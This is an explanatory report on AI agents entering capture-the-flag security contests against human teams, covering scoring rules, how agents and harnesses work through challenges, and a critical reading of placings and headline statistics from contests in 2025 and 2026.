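# AI agents against human teams in capture-the-flag hacking contests

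## What is a capture-the-flag contest, and how does an AI agent enter one?

A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) is a timed computer security competition. Organisers build programs, websites and files with deliberate weaknesses and hide a short string of text, the flag, behind each one. Teams look for the weakness, recover the flag and submit it for points. The DEF CON hacking conference has had a CTF since 1996, and contests now run all year, online and on site, for schoolchildren as well as professionals. Since 2025 some of the entrants have been AI agents. In an agent, a language model chooses an action, runs it through software tools and reads the result before choosing the next. Agents appear on the same scoreboards as human teams, so anyone who knows how the contests work can compare the two fairly directly.

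Flags usually follow a published pattern, such as the contest's name and then some text in curly brackets. The pattern lets players recognize a flag when they find it, and lets software check each submission without a judge. In *CTF Events*, a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021) note that if the text is a phrase or a joke, a player who has half of it can sometimes guess the rest.

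### Formats, categories and levels

Most contests use the jeopardy format, in which teams can solve separate challenges in almost any order. A challenge comes as files to download, a server to connect to, or both. One team's progress doesn't hinder another's, and team members can divide the challenges among themselves.

In the attack-defence format, each team has a machine running several vulnerable services and must break into its rivals' services while repairing its own. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), a finalist's account, explains that at regular intervals, called ticks, the organisers' system checks which stolen flags each team has handed in and then places new flags in every service. Teams earn points for capturing flags, defending successfully and keeping their services working, so a team that switches off a weak service loses points. The format is difficult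 to stage and uncommon in public events, though DARPA, the US defence research agency, used it in 2016 for the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between machines alone. DEF CON CTF has a jeopardy qualifying round, then a final that is mainly attack-defence.

Organisers sort challenges into categories by the skill they test, though the boundaries are loose. Several of the simplified examples below follow Janse van Rensburg and Baker.

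| Category | Usual target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography ("crypto") | Files, sometimes a server | A home-made cipher has a flaw that exposes its secret key. |
| Reverse engineering ("rev") | A downloaded program | A program asks for a password, and the player works out from its machine code which one it will accept. |
| Binary exploitation ("pwn") | A program on a remote server | The player sends more text than the program has reserved room for, and the overflow makes it print the flag. |
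| Web | A website | The player types database commands into a login form, and the site returns a hidden record. |
| Forensics | Files | A corrupted disk image still contains a deleted picture that shows the flag. |
| Open-source intelligence | Public information | The player identifies the street in a photograph from a shop sign. |
| Miscellaneous | Anything | The player reads the code of a maze generator and writes a program that solves the maze. |

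Capture-the-flag contests vary widely in difficulty. picoCTF, from Carnegie Mellon University, is for school and college students aged 13 and over. The 2026 contest ran from 9 to 19 March and allowed teams of up to five. CSAW CTF, which students at New York University organise, has a 48-hour qualifying round and a 36-hour final. Its organisers describe it as entry-level in CSAW's *Capture the Flag '25*, but Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) rate it as moderately difficult in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They rate picoCTF as easier than CSAW CTF because picoCTF's challenges rely on well-known weaknesses and take only a few steps. They rate DEF CON CTF as harder than both, at expert level.

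PlaidCTF also belongs at the expert end. Order of the Overflow's *DC CTF 2021 Finals* (2021) lists a finalist that qualified for DEF CON through PlaidCTF and another contest, HITCON CTF. *CTF WTF*, an introduction on CTFtime, the community's calendar and results website, calls DEF CON CTF "something like a World Cup". Only twelve teams reached the 2025 final, and a finalist may have thirty or more players. A claim that an agent beat human teams therefore means very little unless it names the contest.

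### How to read a placing

The simplest scoring rule gives each challenge a fixed value. Many contests instead use dynamic scoring, in which a challenge loses value as more teams solve it, and the loss also applies to teams that solved it earlier. CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, part of the manual for a common contest platform, gives a formula with three settings: the initial value, the minimum value, and the number of solves at which the challenge reaches that minimum (the "decay"):

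value = initial − (initial − minimum) × (solves ÷ decay)²

The platform rounds the result up and never goes below the minimum. With an initial value of 500, a minimum of 100 and a decay of 20, a challenge is worth 499 points after one solve, 400 after ten, 275 after fifteen and 100 after twenty. A challenge with few solves therefore keeps most of its value. Other contests lower the value by a fixed amount with each solve. SHEcurity CTF's *Scoring Formula*, for a university event in 2026, starts a challenge at 500 points and subtracts 10 for each further solve, down to a minimum of 100.

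A team's score thus depends partly on what other teams do. The organisers of BSidesSF CTF 2026, a contest attached to a San Francisco security conference, warned players on CTFtime that their scores might fall during the game. If many agents solve all the easy challenges, the points for those challenges drop towards the minimum for every team, and the hard challenges decide the ranking. Point totals from different contests therefore can't be compared. The number of challenges solved is a safer figure, although it doesn't reflect how hard they were.

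Speed usually breaks ties. Under picoCTF's *2023 Spring Rules*, if several teams solve everything, the fastest wins. Speed matters more as contests get easier for their entrants. Shapira (2026), a CTF player, reports in the overview *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* that sixteen of 688 teams tied for the maximum score at BSidesSF CTF 2026. A fast agent can finish well above people who solved the same challenges.

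Placings can vary considerably even among agents. In March 2025 the research group Palisade Research and the training company Hack The Box held a contest called AI vs. Humans. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report that four agents each solved 19 of its 20 challenges and came 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd. Their placings differed only because of the time they took. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper on CAI, the highest-placed of the four, reports that the system led the next AI team by 30 minutes.

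Percentages need a similar check, because many teams register for a free online event and never solve anything. AI vs. Humans had 403 registered teams, of which 158 solved at least one challenge, so twentieth place was in the top 5% of registered teams and the top 13% of teams with a solve. At Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger Hack The Box event a week later, 8,129 human teams registered and 3,994 solved something, so the best agent's 859th place was in the top 11% or the top 22%. Petrov and Volkov give both figures for each event, but their abstract includes only the more flattering ones. Although it still includes many casual players, the smaller group is probably the fairer comparison, since a team with no solves may never have opened a challenge.

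### How an agent works through a challenge

An agent starts with what a human player would see. Tang and colleagues tested agents on the challenges from a live university contest and gave them each challenge's name, description, category, point value and files. The model forms a hypothesis about the weakness and writes a command to test it. The harness, the software around the model, runs the command on an isolated machine and returns the output. The model reads the output, revises the hypothesis if necessary and writes another command. This continues until the agent submits a correct flag or uses up its allowance of turns, time or money. In the university experiment, agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the spending limits with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were $3, $5 and $10.

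In an easy cryptography challenge, invented here as an example, the description is "Our intern designed a cipher. Flags look like flag{...}", and there is one small file. The model first runs a command that prints the file's bytes in hexadecimal, and the harness returns a line that starts 0b 0d 11 0b 1e. None of it is readable text. Beginners' ciphers often use XOR, an operation that combines each byte of a message with a byte of a key. Repeating the operation with the same key restores the message. The model first guesses that the key is a single byte. There are only 256 such keys, so it writes a short script to try them all, but every result is gibberish.

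The model next guesses that the key is longer and repeats along the message. Given the flag pattern, the message probably begins with "flag{". A script XORs those five characters with the first five bytes of the file, which cancels out the message and leaves the key, and prints "maple". An English word is unlikely to turn up by chance. The model writes one more script, which XORs the whole file with "maple", repeated, and gets flag{xor_undoes_itself}. The harness submits the string and the scoring system accepts it. The whole job took four commands, all on the agent's own machine, and the failed guess took only a few seconds.

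When the target is a remote service, the agent must keep a connection open and choose each message based on the replies so far, because the service may change state after every exchange. A wrong message can end the session or alter the target, and the agent may then have to reconnect and repeat earlier steps before it can test another idea.

### What the model contributes and what the harness contributes

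In the example, the model knew about XOR, formed the hypotheses, wrote the scripts and interpreted the results. The harness supplied the standing instructions, or prompt, along with a machine to run the scripts on, a record of earlier steps and a way to submit the flag. James Lucassen, who entered an agent called imperturbable in AI vs. Humans, adjusted his prompts to discourage the model from guessing flags by their meaning. The record of earlier steps becomes important on longer challenges, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context window. Shapira describes agents without reliable memory that overwrite working code or return to a theory they have already disproved.

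Tang and colleagues separated the model's contribution from the harness's by running three models in each of four harnesses on the same 17 challenges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 in a commercial security assistant, 11 in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, 7 in an agent from New York University and 3 in the agent from the Cybench benchmark. The first two harnesses let the model type commands directly into a terminal and install whatever tools it needed, while the other two confined it to custom or fixed tools. The model mattered at least as much as the harness, since the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 solved no more than 3 challenges in any of the four. Seventeen challenges is a small set and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the totals are a poor guide to current systems, but gaps this wide show why a result should name both the model and the harness.

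How much the harness matters depends on the contest. Before AI vs. Humans, CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their harness and Lucassen spent 17 on his, while Palisade used Claude Code off the shelf with a CTF prompt. The contest's 20 challenges required no contact with outside machines, and all three entries solved 19. At Cyber Apocalypse, about two-thirds of the 62 challenges did require it. CAI solved 20 and Palisade's Claude Code entry solved 5. Petrov and Volkov blame the low score on their harness, which they had not designed for that kind of work.

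### Autonomous agents, AI-assisted teams and human-only teams

An autonomous agent receives no human help after someone starts it. The clearest cases are contests where entrants submit the agent itself, such as HalCTF, an agents-only event that DEF CON's AI Village scheduled for August 2026. Forkast reported that HalCTF required packaged agents that would run without human intervention. In an AI-assisted team, people direct or correct one or more agents. A human-only team uses no language models. EPFL (2026), the Swiss technical university, required this at the on-site final of its LakeCTF, and UMassCTF (2026) offered an "Old Fashioned" division for players who wanted a more human contest.

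It is not always clear whether an agent competed without human help. Petrov and Volkov present AI vs. Humans as a contest for fully autonomous agents, but *CAI* (2025), an earlier paper on the CAI system, describes its entry as "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision. Even a little supervision can change a result. The commercial agent in the university experiment scored 4,900 points on its own, enough for second place among the human teams. Its developers then returned to the five challenges it had failed and solved two of them by giving the agent occasional help, which raised its score to 5,700, enough for first place. On one of the two, the agent had wasted its budget trying to launch a graphical program on a machine with no display. It succeeded after a person steered it towards reading the program's code. The developers knew in advance which challenges needed attention, so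 a team in a live contest would probably gain less from such help.

In the LiveCTF tournament of one-on-one matches at the 2025 DEF CON final, a player from the team Blue Water ran an autonomous agent in the background while working on each challenge by hand. SRLabs recounts that the agent solved three challenges over five matches, and that the player at one point kept working on a challenge the agent had already finished. Blue Water counts as an AI-assisted team, although the agent solved those three challenges on its own. Organisers of online events cannot easily see what is running on a player's computer, so a "human team" on a recent scoreboard is best understood as a team that did not register as an AI.

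### Live contests and static benchmarks

Researchers also test agents on static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of old challenges. InterCode-CTF has 100 problems from picoCTF, and NYU CTF Bench has 200 from CSAW. Anyone can rerun a benchmark with a new model under the same conditions. But players and organisers often publish solutions after a contest, and a model may have been trained on those solutions or may find them online. Live contests normally use new challenges, so an agent has to work out the solution itself, although it can still use familiar techniques. People also attempt the same challenges over the same hours, and their results give a measure of difficulty that a benchmark score lacks.

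Live results also have drawbacks. Each event happens once, the field of human teams differs each time, and an agent's placing may depend on a broken connection or a late start. Tang and colleagues avoided some of these problems. They commissioned 17 unpublished challenges with help from a security firm, held a 24-hour contest for 95 people, and ran their agents on the same challenges in parallel, with fixed budgets and repeated attempts. But the agents had a separate scoreboard, which showed their cumulative running time rather than time elapsed on the contest clock.

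## How did agents place against human teams in the first open contests of 2025?

In the first open contests that AI agents entered, the best agents finished ahead of most human teams but behind the strongest. picoCTF, AI vs. Humans and Cyber Apocalypse all took place in March 2025, and Airbnb's contest for technology companies followed in June. The models used in these contests are long out of date. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), Anthropic's most advanced available model when its staff began entering contests was Claude Sonnet 3.7. In 2026, the security firm OtterSec claimed in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that public models had become better than the average player and could solve medium-hard challenges from a single prompt. Most of the placings below have been superseded by later contests and are best read as a starting point.

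### AI vs. Humans

Palisade Research and Hack The Box ran this contest over 48 hours on 14–16 March, with a prize pool of $7,500. To make entry as easy as possible for agents, they made all 20 challenges offline tasks in cryptography or reverse engineering. CTFtime lists the difficulty as "Very Easy to Medium", well below the level of an expert contest.

Petrov and Volkov used an agent called React&Plan to set the difficulty. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had built it from little more than prompts, tools and repeated attempts, and it had solved 95% of the InterCode-CTF benchmark. Petrov and Volkov tried it on older challenges in Hack The Box's style and aimed for a contest in which an AI would solve about half the challenges. They greatly underestimated the agents, as even React&Plan, which tied for the lowest score among the seven, solved 14 of the 20 challenges.

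| Agent | Entrant | Challenges solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Alias Robotics, a Spanish company | 19 of 20 | 20th |
| Palisade Claude Code | Palisade Research | 19 of 20 | 21st |
| FCT | A leading AI developer, almost certainly Anthropic | 19 of 20 | 30th |
| imperturbable | James Lucassen | 19 of 20 | 33rd |
| Cyagent | A group of researchers | 18 of 20 | 34th |
| Project S1ngularity | An independent entrant | 14 of 20 | 65th |
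| Palisade React&Plan | Palisade Research | 14 of 20 | 66th |

The agents came from a small group of volunteers. Palisade invited nine startups that work on AI hacking tools, but none took part. Alias Robotics entered without an invitation. The results therefore can't show what the best commercial agents of the time could do, some of which may have been stronger than those that entered.

Lucassen developed imperturbable in 17 hours, compared with 500 for CAI, by building on Claude Code and a modified version of the agent in *EnIGMA*, a paper that reports that giving a model interactive tools improved its benchmark results. He wrote separate prompts for cryptography and reverse engineering, told the model to inspect each task carefully before choosing a strategy, and recommended tools that were easier for a language model to use.

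CAI finished 13 places higher because it was faster, so the extra hours spent on it may have improved its speed somewhat. The contest is a poor test of whether they improved anything else, since both agents solved every challenge that any agent could. CAI is also a general framework for security testing, so its developers presumably didn't spend all 500 hours preparing for this event.

The fastest human teams solved challenges about as quickly as the agents did. Palisade's researchers hadn't expected this, but the players, when asked, said they had years of contest experience and already knew the standard techniques. CAI solved one challenge, ThreeKeys, before any other team, four minutes ahead of the human team M53. Large human teams had no decisive advantage. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that a team of two came second, although many of the top teams had five members.

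### The challenge no agent solved

All the agents failed the final challenge. Anthropic reports in its own account of Claude's contests that about 14% of participating human teams, or roughly 21, solved it, the lowest share for any challenge in the event. Hack The Box counted 19 human teams that solved all 20 challenges, so nearly every team that solved this one also solved the rest.

CAI came 20th, directly behind the 19 human teams that solved every challenge. It was the fastest of the teams that missed a challenge, so more speed would not have raised its rank. *Cybersecurity AI*, the later paper by CAI's developers, contrasts a 95% solve rate for AI teams at this event with 71% for "top human teams". The 71% figure can't describe the top 19 teams, which all solved everything, and it may be an average over a much larger group.

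Nobody has established why the agents failed. Hack The Box offered two explanations, which it called educated guesses. The first was that the solution required running a program and extracting information from its memory, while agents only read code. The claim about agents is doubtful, because Claude Code, which Palisade and Lucassen both used, can run programs. The second was that the program was heavily obfuscated, so a player might have had to collect scattered bytes from it, put them in the right order and run the result to get the flag.

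Later in the same article, Hack The Box blames the format of the data and recommends giving agents the ability to read images, which fits neither guess. It also says the cause might be something else. Most human teams failed the challenge too, so its general difficulty is at least as plausible an explanation as any specific weakness of AI.

Reports of the event differ on how many AIs took part. Petrov and Volkov list seven agents from six teams (Palisade ran two), and four of the agents solved 19 challenges. Hack The Box counts eight AI teams, five of which solved 19. Anthropic also counts eight and ranks Claude fourth among them, but Petrov and Volkov's table has only two agents above the entry in 30th place. The simplest explanation is that their table omits an agent that solved 19 challenges and finished between 21st and 30th.

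The sources also differ on the size of the whole field. Petrov and Volkov count 158 teams with at least one solve, Anthropic gives a total of 161, and *Cybersecurity AI* gives 163 and ranks CAI 21st instead of 20th. "Four of seven" and "five of eight" describe the same contest, and these differences are too small to affect any conclusion about the agents.

### Cyber Apocalypse

Hack The Box's annual Cyber Apocalypse contest ran from 21 to 26 March and was much larger and more varied. It had 18,369 players and 62 challenges in 11 categories, with 77 flags in total because some challenges had more than one. Alias Robotics and Palisade were the only AI teams from the earlier contest to enter, with four agents between them.

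CAI solved 20 challenges and placed 859th. Palisade's agents, which lacked a harness suited to outside machines, did much worse. Its Claude Code entry solved 5 challenges and placed 2,496th. Its entry based on the coding assistant Aider solved 3 and placed 2,953rd, and React&Plan solved 2 and placed 3,199th.

Only a few days earlier, Palisade's Claude Code entry had finished one place behind CAI in AI vs. Humans. The results didn't show the large difference between the two agents, because a simple harness could solve the contest's challenges and nearly all the best agents finished with the same score. Cyber Apocalypse was hard enough to separate them. Agents also failed enough of its challenges for Petrov and Volkov to estimate that agents could solve about half of the challenges that took a median participant an hour.

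CAI's share of challenges solved fell from 95% in the first contest to 32% in the second, but this exaggerates the drop in its performance. Its developers ran it for only three hours in each contest, and three hours was a much smaller part of the second, which had 62 challenges.

### Claude's entries

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests between February and June 2025. The picoCTF entry began on a whim, when Keane Lucas, a member of the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, noticed that the contest had started and pasted the first challenge into the Claude website. Claude solved 32 of the 41 challenges and placed 297th out of 10,460 teams. This is impressive for a casual entry, though picoCTF is one of the easier contests.

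Claude was not fully autonomous at picoCTF. For part of the contest, a researcher copied challenges into Claude's website and discussed them with the model. Progress was slowest during those periods and much faster when Claude could run commands itself on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. Axios reports that the human help in Claude's contests was minor and usually consisted of installing software. By this report's definitions, the picoCTF entry was an AI-assisted team, although the researcher seems to have contributed little to the solutions.

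Claude needed less help at AI vs. Humans. Lucas had given it tools to read the challenge files and submit flags, and several copies of the model worked on different challenges at once. He started the program 32 minutes late, then went back to moving house while it ran. Axios reports that, in what appears to be the same contest, Claude solved 11 challenges in its first ten minutes and five more in the next ten, which took it to fourth place. It finished 30th with 19 solves.

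Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams if it had started on time. Petrov and Volkov's table has two agents above 22nd place, so Anthropic must have worked from a different version of the standings. Measured from when it started, Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes.

Claude faced tougher opponents in the Airbnb contest on 24–26 June. About 180 invited teams from technology companies took part, each with up to five people. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges within an hour and rose to fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and dropped to 39th, as human teams kept working through the harder challenges.

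The first hour at Airbnb looked much like the start of AI vs. Humans, but the final placings differed, partly because the agents' early solves covered all but one challenge at AI vs. Humans and fewer than half at Airbnb. An agent that quickly solves whatever it can will do very well in a contest where it can solve most of the challenges, but a longer contest gives human teams time to overtake it by solving the others. Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, two expert events in April.

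Two of the seven contests were regional rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, not capture-the-flag events. In these rounds, student teams keep a network running while the organisers' hackers attack it. Claude came 10th of 28 teams in the qualifier in February and 6th of 9 in the two-day regional final in March. Neither placing is directly comparable with the students' results. The attackers targeted Claude less aggressively in the qualifier, and in the final, unlike the human teams, it did not have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras.

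### The percentiles, worked both ways

The table below shows each agent's place as a percentage of all registered teams and as a percentage of the teams that solved at least one challenge. A lower percentage is better.

| Agent and contest | Place | Among registered teams | Among teams with a solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, AI vs. Humans | 20th | Top 5.0% of 403 | Top 12.7% of 158 |
| React&Plan, AI vs. Humans | 66th | Top 16.4% of 403 | Top 41.8% of 158 |
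| Claude, picoCTF | 297th | Top 2.8% of 10,460 | Top 4.5% of 6,533 |
| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 859th | Top 10.6% of 8,129 | Top 21.5% of 3,994 |
| Palisade Claude Code, Cyber Apocalypse | 2,496th | Top 30.7% of 8,129 | Top 62.5% of 3,994 |
| React&Plan, Cyber Apocalypse | 3,199th | Top 39.4% of 8,129 | Top 80.1% of 3,994 |

The choice of which teams to count matters most for the weak entries. React&Plan solved 2 of 62 challenges at Cyber Apocalypse, which put it in the top 40% of registered teams but the bottom fifth of teams that solved at least one challenge. Palisade's Claude Code entry likewise drops from the top third to the bottom half when only teams that solved a challenge are counted.

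The gap between an agent's percentile among all registered teams and its percentile among active teams, those that solved at least one challenge, also varies by contest. About 61% of the teams registered for AI vs. Humans never solved a challenge, compared with 51% at Cyber Apocalypse and 38% at picoCTF, so counting all registered teams improves the agents' apparent placement most at AI vs. Humans. Among active teams, Claude's percentile at picoCTF was nearly three times better than CAI's at AI vs. Humans, although their placements among registered teams were similar ("top 3%" and "top 5%"). The picoCTF field included many schoolchildren.

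Press coverage has sometimes mixed the two bases for these percentages. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes AI vs. Humans as six AI teams against roughly 150 human teams, then puts the best AI in the top 5%. That AI placed twentieth, which is in the top 13% of a field that size. The headline is fair for the typical human team, since most of the agents beat most of the human teams, but the article also notes that the best human teams kept up.

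### CAI's early leads and final places

CAI's developers have publicised both its early position and its final place in each contest. In AI vs. Humans it was 6th after three hours and finished 20th. In Cyber Apocalypse it was 22nd after three hours and finished 859th. The developers switched the agent off at the three-hour mark both times, while other teams kept playing, according to their first paper, *CAI*.

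CAI's early stop probably made little difference in AI vs. Humans. It had one challenge left, and no other agent solved that challenge either, although some ran for longer. CAI fell 14 places because more human teams solved every challenge.

Cyber Apocalypse is harder to judge because CAI stopped after capturing 30 of the 77 flags, and nobody knows how many more it would have found. Its final place of 859th probably understates what it could have done in five days. Its 22nd place after three hours is not a reliable guide either. An agent that attempts many challenges at once will collect the easy flags sooner than people who take them one by one, and some teams may hardly have begun by then in a five-day event. Claude slowed down at Airbnb, so CAI might not have kept up its early rate.

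*CAI* also reports "a clear improvement" between the two contests, from 19 flags in the first three hours to 30, and attributes it to upgrades to the system. But those flags came from 19 challenges in the first contest and 20 in the second, because most of the extra flags were in challenges that had several. The two contests also used different challenges, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress.

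Later in 2025 the developers let CAI run for longer, which makes its record easier to interpret.

| Contest | Field | Highest place | Final place | Time active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | About 160 active teams | 6th | 20th | 3 hours |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 teams | 22nd | 859th | 3 hours |
| Dragos OT CTF | More than 1,200 teams | 1st | 6th | 24 hours |
| Pointer Overflow CTF | 635 teams | 14th | 21st | 24 hours |
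| Neurogrid | 155 AI teams | 1st | 1st | About 43 hours |

The 48-hour Dragos contest covered the security of industrial equipment. CAI reached 10,000 points about ten minutes before the fastest human team and was in first place after seven hours. *Cybersecurity AI* lists this as "Rank 1 at Dragos OT", but CAI finished sixth. Its developers paused it halfway through the contest, but it had scored its last points more than three hours before that, so the pause does not obviously explain the lost places. CAI ended with 32 of the 34 flags and 18,900 points, while the leading human teams had 19,900. The 1,000-point difference equals the value of Moot Force, a challenge CAI could not solve. As at AI vs. Humans, one hard challenge was probably enough to keep it behind the best human teams.

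Pointer Overflow ran for 64 days, and CAI joined on day 51. CAI solved 44 challenges in its first eight and a half hours and 58 in total. Its developers calculate that it would have reached the maximum score after running for about two more days. That projection assumes a steady pace, but CAI had already slowed sharply, with the last 14 solves taking most of its running time. The remaining challenges were presumably harder than the ones it had chosen first.

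After Pointer Overflow, the developers changed CAI so that it could recover from errors and keep its progress over long sessions. At Neurogrid, a contest for agents that Hack The Box held in November 2025, it captured 41 of the 45 flags and won the $50,000 top prize. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an entry by a single participant that captured 38 flags and came fifth. He solved none of the challenges by hand, but he restarted the agents and prompted them to try something new when they gave up.

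## What changed in contests of ordinary difficulty from late 2025?

Between November 2025 and March 2026, agents went from beating most human teams in easy and medium contests to solving every challenge in one such contest. Over the same months, many of the strongest human teams began running agents themselves, which makes the later scoreboards harder to interpret. Nearly all the figures come from companies, agent developers or players, and hardly anyone independent has checked them.

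### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box ran the NeuroGrid contest that CAI won alongside a human-only version, with the same 36 challenges over the same 72 hours in November 2025. The challenges covered nine domains and four levels of difficulty. The human-only version had 1,337 registered teams and the AI version had 156. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, from March 2026, compares the 958 human teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. The figures come from the company that ran the event, which sells security training and wrote the report for corporate security chiefs.

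The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. CAI's 41 of 45 flags are presumably the same AI result, since some challenges had several flags. CAI slowed down much as Claude had at Airbnb. *Cybersecurity AI* reports 15 solved challenges in the first hour and 30 successful exploits in the first eight, so the remaining flags took most of CAI's 43 hours.

No AI team solved Gemsmith, Mantra or The Bank That Breathed Numbers. 0ca, who came fifth among the AI teams, lists the first two as binary exploitation and the third as a blockchain challenge. Hack The Box rated Gemsmith as medium and the other two as hard. The best human team solved all three.

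Most of the AI entrants are best described as AI-assisted teams, since people could supervise and redirect the agents. The teams connected their agents to the contest through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a model to call outside tools. Supervision varied even within one entry. 0ca says his agent worked "without any manual intervention", but five of the 30 challenges he lists as solved came from a "Human-in-the-Loop" phase, in which he worked interactively with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a code editor.

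Hack The Box describes no check that the human-only teams avoided AI, and seems to have counted teams as human-only because they entered that version. If some of them secretly used language models, the true gap between people with and without AI was larger than the published one. Teams also chose which version to enter, although Hack The Box calls the event a "controlled comparison". Someone who enters a contest for agents has probably built or configured one, while the human-only version was open to anyone curious enough to register. Some of the gap may come from that difference in who took part.

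### What the headline figures measure

The most widely repeated figures, 73% for AI teams and 46% for human teams, are the shares of teams that solved at least one challenge, out of those that attempted one. For human teams, the count was 441 of 958, or 46%. For AI teams, Hack The Box gives 87 of 120, which is 72.5%, so the published 73.3% is either a small error or based on a count of 88. A team could reach this threshold with one very easy flag, so the comparison shows how many teams got started and is weak evidence of how good they were.

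A second pair of figures, 27% and 16%, is more informative. According to the report's cover, these are the average solve rates for AI and human teams that had completed a challenge, equal to about ten and six of the 36 challenges. But Hack The Box's press release described the 16% as the solve rate of "top human-only teams". That is hard to believe, because solving six challenges would be a poor result for a top team in a contest where the winner solved all 36.

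The claim that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams comes from a different calculation, which covers all 1,078 active teams:

advantage = average, over all challenges, of (share of AI teams that solved it ÷ share of human teams that solved it)

Hack The Box chose this method so that the most popular challenges wouldn't dominate the result. But a challenge with almost no solves counts as much as any other, and its ratio can depend on one or two teams. Only three human teams solved a secure coding challenge about a bus ticketing system, according to *Neurogrid CTF: Human-Only 2025*, a write-up by a solo player who finished in the top four. 0ca's agent also solved it. One solve among 120 AI teams and three among 958 human teams give a ratio of 2.7, and a second AI solve would double it to 5.3.

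A rough check using the other published figures gives a smaller advantage than "3.2 times", though still a large one. If teams with no solves count as zero, the average active AI team solved 19.6% of the challenges and the average active human team 7.4%, a ratio of about 2.7.

### How the advantage varied

The advantage in solve rate shrank among stronger teams, while the advantage in speed grew.

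| Teams compared | AI solve rate relative to human | AI speed relative to human |
|---|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

Hack The Box concludes that AI helps experts work faster more than it helps them solve harder problems. That may be right, but the ratio of AI teams' solve rate to human teams' would be smaller among strong teams anyway, because no team can solve more than 100% of the challenges. If the top human teams solve 60%, a perfect AI team can reach at most 1.67 times their rate. Among weak teams that solve 5%, the ratio could reach 20.

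The top tier is also small. If Hack The Box ranked the two groups separately, the top 5% contained about six AI teams and 48 human teams. The AI teams could easily have a higher average than the human teams and still lose to the best of them, and that seems to have happened. With eight times as many teams in the contest, humans also had more chances to produce an exceptional one.

The AI advantage was 2.4 times on very easy challenges, peaked at 3.89 times on medium ones and fell to 2.97 times on hard ones. Hack The Box interprets the fall as a limit on what AI can do when a challenge demands creativity. The three challenges that no AI team solved may explain most of the fall. 0ca lists eight hard challenges, including two that no AI team solved. If Hack The Box entered those two as zeros, the ratio on the other hard challenges was close to 4, and the same correction puts medium challenges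 only slightly above that. AI teams would then have kept nearly their full advantage on the hard challenges they could solve. They did reach a limit on the two they couldn't, but the averages are weak evidence that their advantage declines on hard challenges in general.

The ratios also don't show how few teams solved anything difficult. Even on challenges rated easy, the average solve rate was 20.1% for AI teams and 5.9% for human teams, so a typical AI team at NeuroGrid was still far from solving every challenge.

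The AI teams' advantage varied widely by domain. It was largest, at 5.15 times, in secure coding, where players repair flawed programs, and smallest, at 1.68 times, in forensics. It was 2.09 times in coding and 2.17 in reverse engineering. Hack The Box attributes the pattern to a divide between structured and creative work, and describes coding and reverse engineering as close to parity among elite teams. Ratios above 2 are not close to parity, so these figures probably cover all teams, not just elite ones. Each domain had only about four challenges, including the ticketing system with its three human solves, so a different set could have changed the order.

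Accounts of the AI teams' speed differ. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average, whereas Hack The Box's report has them 43% faster. The report uses the median time among teams that solved each challenge, so a group of very slow AI teams could raise the mean without changing the median much. There seems to have been such a group, as SecurityBrief UK reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops, which Hack The Box linked to limited oversight and little skill with the tools.

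The fourfold speed advantage at the top may also overstate how fast the agents work. An agent can start on every challenge at once, while a small human team has to take most of them in turn. If each challenge is timed from the start of the contest, the agent will appear much faster even where it needs just as many minutes of work. This makes no difference to someone trying to win a contest, but it does matter for Hack The Box's advice to employers. The press release also presents the speed figure as "up to 4.1x more output", although the top AI teams solved only 1.69 times as much.

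0ca thought afterwards that he had been too cautious. He began by running a free model, Grok 4.1 Fast, on six machines, and it solved eight challenges, including a hard coding challenge. He moved to more expensive models only gradually. On the last day he tried OpenAI's coding agent Codex for the first time, and it solved two hard and two medium challenges. He wrote that next time he would run as many machines as there were challenges and start four different agents in parallel from the beginning. A similar plan won BSidesSF CTF four months later.

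### BSidesSF CTF 2026

CTFtime's *BSidesSF CTF 2026* lists a 48-hour contest that began on 20 March, with no limit on team size. The contest's challenges are mostly easy to medium. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), written by a player who competed in both 2025 and 2026, directly compares the two years.

In 2025, according to this account, almost half the players in the room had ChatGPT open. ChatGPT could solve easy challenges but not the high-value ones, and only the winning team came close to solving everything. In 2026, sixteen of the 688 teams solved everything, and every challenge had at least 25 solves. The player doubts that easier challenges explain the change. He says the tough binary exploitation challenges would almost certainly have gone unsolved a year earlier.

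He installed standard security tools on a virtual machine, wrote a script with AI help to download the challenges, and opened a separate Claude Code session for each one. He told the model, Claude Opus 4.6, little more than to solve the challenge and track its progress. He checked the sessions and sometimes suggested a better direction. A $100-a-month subscription provided just enough usage for the whole contest. He reports that Claude Code and Codex could solve everything except a few open-source intelligence challenges.

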